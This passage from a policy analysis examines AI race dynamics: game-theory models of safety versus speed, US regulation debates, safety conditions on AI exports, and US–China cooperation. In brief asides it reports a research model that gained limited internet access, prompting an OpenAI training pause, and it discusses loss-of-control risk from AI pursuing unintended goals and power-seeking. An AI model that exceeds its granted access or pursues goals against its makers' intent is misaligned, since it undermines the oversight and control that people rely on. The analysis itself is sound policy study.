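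Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can partly or wholly cancel its own benefit. For example, two states might use a weak version of a technology, with a 5 percent risk of disaster, because a stronger version has a 30 percent risk. If researchers cut the stronger version's risk to 15 percent, both states might switch to it, which would triple the risk they run.

### When both sides would rather slow down

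*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), simplifies the choice further. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at baseline has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

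Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 18. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below and above 18.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 63 |
| It stays at baseline while the other accelerates | 42 | 27 |
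| Both accelerate | 60 | 45 |

At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by accelerating, so both accelerate and end up with 60 instead of 70. At a cost of 25, neither wants to accelerate if the other stays at baseline, but a country that expects the other to accelerate does better by accelerating too, getting 45 instead of 27. Two countries that would both prefer to slow down could then race because each wrongly believes the other is racing. American beliefs about China's aims are therefore important.

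In a version of their model with repeated decisions, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the slower programme brings good returns in the meantime. They also mention cases the model leaves out, such as a reckless programme that might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slowed it down, or a second country that might benefit by learning from the first.

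*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that can change speed at any moment. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, it is no longer a stable outcome for the companies to race regardless of what the other does.

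Fudenberg and Koh also find that hiding capabilities can make restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy usually helps. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's analysis choose only once, so they can learn that a rival is close but cannot use that information to respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, companies can respond to a rival's move, so a company gains more from breaking away if it can hide a new AI model for longer.

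*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might matter by modelling three laboratories as they go from AI that automates much of software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the laboratories race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule, with a chance of about 4 percent. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent.

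Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly the laboratories respond to competition so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore better at comparing remedies than at predicting the danger. Restraint by a single laboratory is one remedy that does poorly, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

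Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors usually mean more danger. When more firms divide the same resources, they put a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain point, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Spending a lead on safety

In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning to argue *for* racing. He claimed that the United States needs a large lead over China so that it can use part of that lead to work on safety when AI becomes most dangerous. The formula Δ/*e* supports his argument. With enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 percent.

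The argument for winning the race is stronger for someone who thinks American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a careful developer that finishes second does not reduce it.

However, a country that widens its lead may also make its rival more hostile. If American policy increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. In the model, a developer also cannot skip safety work now to build a lead that would let it take more precautions later, because Δ is the difference in capability before either team decides how many precautions to take.

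Several American companies are competing hard at the frontier, which may also prevent any of them from using the lead over China to be more careful. Suppose the best American laboratory is ahead of another American one by 0.1 and of the best Chinese one by 0.5, with enmity of 1 among all three. It can then choose a safety level of only 0.1 before the second American laboratory would overtake it. The United States could use the larger lead only if its own laboratories slowed down together.

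Even a leader with no close competitor might not use its lead to slow down for safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader always does, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead brings higher profits for as long as it lasts, so the leader gives up some profit by pausing.

In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up receives a payoff of 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is less than 2 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival will instead keep pace with safety knowledge after catching up, the leader prefers to slow down. So whether a leader uses its lead to improve safety depends partly on how it expects its rival to behave after catching up.

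In their model, the leader also races forever if safety knowledge is too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long. So Aschenbrenner's argument is least reliable when extra safety is most needed. A government could still order the leader to pause, but it would then be relying on regulation as well as on the lead.

### Evidence from players and developers

All these results follow from assumptions about rational teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* tested how people behave by having pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and their fear of falling behind, as well as their general attitude to risk.

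The participants were playing a game whose payoffs may have encouraged unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of what appears to be the same game. In each round, two safe companies earn 1 point each, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one company is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its opponent earns 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earns more points in every round, even if the opponent copies it, and some players may simply have wanted more points. The only drawback comes later, as a growing risk to the company that made the choice, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster harms everyone.

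Evidence about AI developers is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, because each would gain from a rule that bound everyone but lose by slowing down alone. But established companies might also support such a rule to keep out new competitors.

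Some companies' lobbying does not fit the prisoner's dilemma so well. A company that cuts corners only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them too, although a state law might not bind its Chinese rivals. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

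There is also some evidence of restraint. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, passing up sales to everyone else. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay selling a model for safety reasons, but not that it will slow its research on the next one.

### Safety as a selling point abroad

Competition for foreign customers violates most of the assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice*. Contracts come up for renewal, so the race has no single finish, and a faulty product can harm its seller without harming competitors. Customers can also pay more for a safer product.

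Competition can even increase safety under these conditions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency faces penalties or damage to its reputation. A safer chatbot reduces these losses and helps the agency take business from its competitors. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

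The developer may spend too little on safety, because the agencies keep part of the benefit from a safer model. In the tuberculosis-screening package, the hospital-software company that deals with the health ministry would have a strong reason to prevent errors, while the company that built the underlying model might have a weaker one. Tsoy's results apply to ordinary errors, though, not to catastrophes.

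Whether testing is profitable for a supplier also depends on who hears about a fault. Suppose the ministry offers a five-year contract worth $5 million a year. The supplier can deliver now, with a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, or spend three months on tests that would remove the fault.

- If a fault would cost the supplier this contract and five others like it, delivering now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 6 × $25 million = $15 million.
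- If testing gives a competitor a 20 percent chance of taking the contract, the expected cost of testing is about $6 million, including the three months' lost income.

The supplier should test, but if the other customers never heard about the fault, delivering now would cost only $2.5 million on average, and the supplier would earn more by hurrying. The Institute for Progress's proposal to give foreign buyers tools for testing American models could therefore reassure buyers and make careful suppliers more competitive.

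Lock-in weakens the incentive to be safe here. A ministry that cannot afford to switch will keep paying a careless supplier, so a fault costs the supplier less. Lock-in also makes losing the first contract more costly, because the competitor that wins it will probably win the renewals too. Both effects encourage suppliers to deliver early, so the more lock-in exporters create, the more their market resembles Armstrong's race.

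*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a competitor's experience. A supplier that enters the Kenyan market second could avoid the first supplier's mistakes, unless the first has already locked in the customers.

Buyers are also unlikely to pay for protection against harm to other people. A health ministry has good reason to pay for accurate X-ray readings, but much less reason to pay extra so that the same model cannot help criminals attack another country's power grid. Competition for customers therefore does more to prevent everyday faults than to prevent the disasters described in models of the AI race.

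Export contracts can also affect how much computing power is available for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explains that a developer can take this computing power from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces sales but does not delay the next model. A supplier that has promised a foreign government a fixed amount of capacity for five years is less able to do this, and might have to slow its work on more capable models instead.

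## Regulation and deployment: whether the race argument weakens safeguards

When companies cut corners because they expect their rivals to, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States reply that American rules don't bind Chinese laboratories, so slowing American developers would only help China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this reasoning, gaining an extra month does more for national security than removing any risk that oversight could address, so a government should win first and regulate afterwards.

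Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves aside the question of whether AI is really a race. The article takes national security as the goal and asks what would have to be true for dropping rules to serve it. Three premises would have to hold together:

1. *Durable lead.* A burst of speed gained by dropping rules becomes a gap that rivals cannot soon close.
2. *Drag.* Rules cost enough time or money that removing them makes developers noticeably faster. (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it says that rules cause a lot of drag.)
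3. *Net security benefit.* Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than fast, lightly governed release takes away.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's figures on the first premise come mostly from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 within a year. China narrowed these gaps with far less computing power than the United States.

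Scores like these can exaggerate how far a rival has caught up. Once both countries' models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap in scores has to close, even if a gap remains on harder work. Measuring the lag in months avoids much of this problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The leading closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese, so these lags are a fair guide to the gap between the two countries, at least for models that the public can use.

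Open models seem to lag further on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, which developers cannot train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. But Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) had reported in June that two evaluations found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in that field.

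The 17-benchmark comparison also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Abiri's figures stop a month later, when the gap was still near its smallest, so they made the trend look steeper than it was. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that Moonshot's previous model, K3, cut a lag of more than a year to about four months. The lag has grown and then shrunk, but it has not disappeared.

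All this counts against the first premise, though for a slightly different reason than Abiri's. American companies have kept a lead but have not lengthened it by working faster. If Chinese developers advance partly by studying and copying American models, they trail by roughly the time that copying takes. In that case, when an American company works faster, everyone's next model arrives sooner and the company's lead stays about the same.

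Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself very fast can therefore accept every figure above and still want to drop the rules.

### What rules cost in time

Abiri collects cases in which good oversight saved time. Britain's financial regulator cut the average wait for authorisation by 40 percent by letting companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process with fixed deadlines and more money for reviewers. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it spent clearing other companies' data by 58 percent.

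Most of these cases compare good oversight with worse oversight, whereas the Regulation Sacrifice compares oversight with none. A drug review of 9.9 months is short by earlier standards, but at about 300 days it is still more than three times Kimi's lag. Abiri also cites, as evidence about AI rules, a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main spur to growth, but the survey answers were about digital assets. Abiri admits that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to American banks' costs and hit small banks hardest.

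China also regulates its AI developers, but it has softened some rules for the sake of speed. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE waited about six months for its assessment, while later models got through in weeks. Beijing also dropped a plan for blanket licensing, apparently because it wanted the industry to grow.

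If a government review delayed the public release of every American model by 90 days, and Chinese developers carried on as before, the latest US lead over Kimi would shrink from 93 days to three. A 30-day review would leave a lead of 63 days. The loss would happen only once, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one. Chinese developers who learn from released American models would also have to wait. If a 90-day review delayed them by 45 days, the lead would be 48 days.

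So the second premise is plausible for long reviews before release, but much less so for requirements to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which do not delay release.

### Whether speed makes a country safer

Supporters of racing expect a lead in AI to deter attacks, as clearly superior weapons often can, and to improve intelligence and military planning. Abiri argues that releasing AI quickly and with little governance gives adversaries the same abilities a few months later. Abiri expects the harm to come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from help with biological weapons, and eventually from AI that nobody can control.

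Cybersecurity offers some early evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but users had not yet received. Anyone who downloads such a model can try the same thing, and no government can recall the downloaded copies.

An American lead of several months helps defenders only if they can use the stronger model before attackers have an equal one. That requires a restricted release, or early access for the people who maintain browsers and power grids. A company that releases a powerful model to everyone on the first day, with weak safeguards, loses most of that protection. The third premise may therefore hold for a country that moves fast and keeps its safeguards, but it gives the least support to loosening them, which is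 the policy it is supposed to justify.

### The race argument in Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "winning the AI race" that month, said the way to win was to innovate and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google had asked in March for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI had said state rules could undermine national security. Congress did not enact the moratorium.

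The attempt to limit state laws continued. In June 2026 Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some of them. It also reported that the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A discrimination law has little effect on who trains the most capable model, so fear of China is unlikely to be the only motive.

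The executive order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21, 2026, would have placed far lighter demands on companies than most state laws do. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it mostly directed the government to strengthen its own computer defences. Developers could also voluntarily give officials and "trusted partners" access to a powerful model up to 90 days before its release, to find and patch vulnerabilities. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

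Trump may have had other reasons for postponing the order. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had spoken to him in the hours before, and a source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the president "just hates regulation". Sources told Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) that several chief executives could not attend the signing. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. According to Fortune (2026), he believes more broadly that federal regulation would hurt American companies and delay AI's benefits, as well as help China.

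Trump signed the order twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Tech Policy Press explains that the order is still voluntary and still forbids mandatory licensing. Agencies had until August 1 to design the process, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes government access of up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, though this figure and the 90-day one may not cover the same period. Here the race argument helped to delay a mild measure by twelve days and perhaps to shorten the review.

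Ten days after the signing, the same administration blocked foreigners' access to Fable 5. Later in June, it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Sacks protested that the country was departing from its strategy for winning the race. For a few weeks, concern about a dangerous model had outweighed concern about competition with China. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that officials who put off carefully considered rules would later make rules in a panic.

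Trump used the race argument again on September 13, a day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that the president accepted that AI needed some regulation but named none. He blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings and said that he wanted to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", but not ones that would make the country lose its edge. The next day, Chitwood (2026) reported a shorter answer from Trump, given almost in full in the headline *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*.

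Sacks, by contrast, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He may only have been testing whether they were serious, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If American companies could safely stop by agreement, China's progress would be a poor reason to oppose a law that made them slow down.

### State laws and companies' own restraint

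California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers anyway. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
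| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. None of the duties in the table requires a company to get official permission before releasing a model. The race argument did not prevent these laws, but it may have helped keep them light.

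Companies have also limited their own work when no law required it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause and Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 show that fierce competition leaves some room for caution, but the companies chose the terms and could end the restraint at any time. OpenAI also released two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, in the month its pause began.

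A Chinese company has shown some restraint too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Nobody outside the company could check its figures at launch, and users may be able to restore the ability by retraining the model. Still, Moonshot gave up some capability for safety while it was trying to catch up, which suggests that it cares about more than speed.

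### Rivalry without China

American companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that competitive pressure had driven progress through "constant leapfrogging" between labs.

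The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese competition drives American AI companies. 佘 points out that Chinese developers released no flagship model for more than two months after late July. American companies kept releasing theirs during this period. OpenAI released two models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. This suggests that the American companies were mainly competing with one another. The evidence is weak, though, because they plan models many months ahead and K3 had only recently narrowed the gap.

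Disagreements between American companies may be more informative. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop. OpenAI and the two men's companies compete with the same Chinese laboratories, so Chinese competition alone cannot explain their disagreement. Differences in their market positions or their leaders' views of the risks might help explain it.

Better evidence would have to come from records that companies rarely publish. Researchers could compare how long a company tested its models after American rivals released new models with how long it tested them after equally strong Chinese releases. If testing became shorter only after the American releases, domestic rivalry would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also look at sales to customers who will not buy Chinese AI, such as many American government offices. If a company hurries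 to win one of these contracts, fear of losing it to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot can't be the reason.

On the evidence so far, commercial rivalry probably explains most of the companies' haste. Talk of China seems to matter more in politics, where it helps defeat rules that would let every company slow down together. Even there it is one influence among several, since Trump's dislike of regulation and the companies' lobbying would remain if nobody mentioned China.

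### Safety conditions on export packages

The exports programme gives Washington an unusual chance to ask for safety tests, because the companies want its help. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) includes several security requirements. Each team must describe how it will protect privacy, software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will meet. It must also identify any products, destinations or users that export controls might cover and describe how it will comply.

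The call does not require any test of how the AI model behaves. The required contents of a proposal and the four factors that determine whether it is accepted do not mention accuracy, dangerous answers or resistance to jailbreaks. The team selling the tuberculosis-screening service would have to explain how it will protect patients' X-rays from theft, but not how many cases the service misses. The same requirements apply to the call's other example applications, which include defence and transportation. One factor includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", so an official could ask for test results, but applicants do not have to supply any.

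The call for proposals may leave out tests for reasons other than the race. It comes from a trade office and mainly serves to decide which companies deserve help. A buyer's own medical regulator may test the service, and leading developers voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. But fear of delay would be a poor reason to leave tests out, since Commerce allows itself 60 days to judge a complete proposal and companies could do much of the testing in that time.

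IFP had recommended more safeguards. Besides customer checks, resale limits and inspections for large exports of computing power, it wants companies to submit plans for cyber, physical and staff security. They would also certify that nobody would use the hardware for unapproved military or surveillance purposes, and tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if it changed hands. In high-risk countries, they would have to meet stricter federal security standards. Companies that complied could get faster licence reviews. IFP also argues that export packages with these safeguards would be less exposed to sudden changes in export controls, which could prevent later delays. The call adopted the idea of cybersecurity standards but not IFP's resale limits or inspection rights, although an export licence can impose its own conditions.

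Those measures would protect chips and model weights, but they would not prevent a model from giving bad answers. For that problem, IFP proposes a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", software and hardware that buyers could use to test models themselves. The health ministry could check whether a model obeys local law, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Confidential computing would let the ministry test a closed model on its own premises without seeing the weights, and confirm that the model it later uses is the one it tested. The ministry could run the same tests on a Chinese model.

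IFP would give priority to packages that include the toolkit but would not require it. A small ministry might also lack staff who can interpret the results.

### The case for light rules

Delay can also hurt people. Suppose the screening service would find 40 cases of tuberculosis a week that doctors now miss. A 90-day review would postpone about 510 diagnoses. If the review had a 10 percent chance of catching a fault that would wrongly reassure 3,000 patients, it would prevent 300 errors on average. If a late diagnosis and a false all-clear are equally bad, the review would do more harm than good. A 30-day review with the same chance of catching the fault would postpone only about 170 diagnoses and would be worthwhile. Even a small chance of a catastrophe could justify the longer review, so people who disagree about that chance will disagree about the rule.

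Reviews can also create a bottleneck. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had released six models in one recent three-month period. If each review took 90 days, officials would have about six models to examine at any time, and it is unclear whether the government has enough experts. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that choosing "trusted partners" by a secret standard would let officials favour some companies over others. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* argues that robust competition is often the best regulation, but competition works better against faults that customers notice than against dangers to other people.

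The strategic part of the defence is that a less careful rival may set the standard. If American models arrive late, hospitals and programmers abroad may build on Chinese ones, which American safety rules will not cover. This danger was credible by late 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that one widely used index ranked Kimi above every American model except Claude Opus 5.5, and that Kimi was half that model's price. Open weights make the problem worse because a developer cannot recall a model after a careless release.

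This argument is strong against a long review that only American companies must undergo, but much weaker against incident reports or audits that don't delay release. It also depends on the rival being less careful, and Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model's hacking skills is a reason to check that for each company.

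## Cooperation between rivals: whether race framing makes it harder

One objection to American AI regulation is that it would bind American laboratories but leave their Chinese rivals free to carry on. An agreement between the United States and China would remove that objection, but governments that see each other as opponents in a race may struggle to reach one. Critics also think race framing, which describes AI as a contest that one country will win and others lose, can create such a contest.

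### How talk of a race could start one

The critics' argument relies on the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. With AI, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Washington announces a race and says it intends to win.
2. Beijing reads American policy in that light. Chip controls look like an attempt to hold China back, and export packages that exclude Chinese suppliers look like an attempt to shut it out of foreign markets.
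3. Each side hides more of its work in case it helps the other. Each then knows less about its rival and has to assume the worst.
4. Joint safety work becomes suspect. A Chinese researcher who asks how an American laboratory contains its models might really want to know what the models can do. An American proposal to slow down might be a trick to preserve a lead.

By the end both sides are racing, and the officials who warned of a race seem to have been right.

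Some evidence supports the second step. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further and thought more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Such commentary is weak evidence of what China's leaders think in private, but it shows that the containment reading is common.

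The third step fits the facts less well. Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models, and Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy around AI than there was around nuclear weapons. American laboratories reveal less, but they also have commercial reasons for that.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned early on that the rhetoric of a race carries risks, as does an actual race. These include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The rhetoric alone could lead a government to loosen its rules out of fear of a rival that was not racing. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, similarly argue that the framing's power comes more from its potential to be self-fulfilling than from its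 accuracy.

The argument works only if Beijing's decision whether to race depends on what it expects Washington to do. If China would race whatever Americans said, American rhetoric could not be blamed for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation.

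### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to build superintelligence first. They accept two premises of the case for racing and argue that these make a race self-defeating:

- The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
- Governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

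The first premise requires a sudden jump in ability. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or intervene in time. Superintelligence would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

If both premises hold, China would see an American project nearing completion as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Better security would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if its spies could not steal the research it needed to keep pace.

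Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States might avoid a serious risk of war. If China didn't realise what was at stake, the United States would have no need to race. The project is unlikely to stay secret, given the buildings and electricity it would need. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

If the first premise is true, people would also be more likely to lose control of the system, because a sudden jump leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people power over everyone else in their own country, and so threaten the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

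Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma. Both countries do best if both hold back, but each would rather race than hold back alone. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, but their text requires this version.)

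If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even quite imperfect verification could support an agreement.

The worse a race would be, the less sure a country needs to be of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. In the RAND model discussed earlier, with a shared cost of 25, a country should hold back only if it is at least 72 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose American speeches lowered China's confidence in US restraint from 80 to 60 percent. China would switch to racing at that cost, but would still hold back under Katzke and Futerman's figures. At RAND's lower cost of 10, it would race at either level of confidence. Race talk therefore does the most damage when leaders think the dangers are serious but not overwhelming.

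Exaggerating a rival's ambitions can have the same effect. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. If it thought the chance of China building one was only 5 percent, it would hold back.

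Leaders who are confident that they could control superintelligence and survive the race to it would not be in a trust dilemma. If racing while the other country held back were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. The conclusion therefore depends both on the dangers being real and on leaders believing in them.

*The Manhattan Trap* also leaves most of the case for AI exports unchallenged. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so an official can accept their whole argument and still want hospitals abroad to use American AI.

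### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also warn of three dangers, but theirs do not all depend on the same premises.

| Danger | What has to be true | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | A lead can bring lasting dominance, and the rival might gain it | A country that does not race could also be overtaken |
| War | A race makes leaders fear a shift in power or misjudge a crisis | Both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes attacking very risky |
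| Loss of control | AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and haste leaves less time to prevent this | Researchers disagree about how likely this is |

The danger of being overtaken is a reason not to race only if an American race would make China join in or go faster. Otherwise, it would be a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues warn of such a reaction, saying that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

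Leaders might start a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would risk nuclear war over work that looked harmless. The danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, or lead each side to think it would win. A large share of advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a crisis could already lead to war.

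Games offer some evidence about preventive attacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and companies. Players whose country was behind often started a conflict near the end of the game to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance, even when safety work had gone well. Those playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. But players do not face the consequences of a real war, and their portrayal of China may reflect their own assumptions more than how Beijing would act.

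Loss of control requires no hostility between countries, and competition among American companies could also cause it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Loss of control offers the best basis for cooperation of the three dangers, because neither government would gain if the other lost control of its AI.

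Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against it.

### Negotiating from strength

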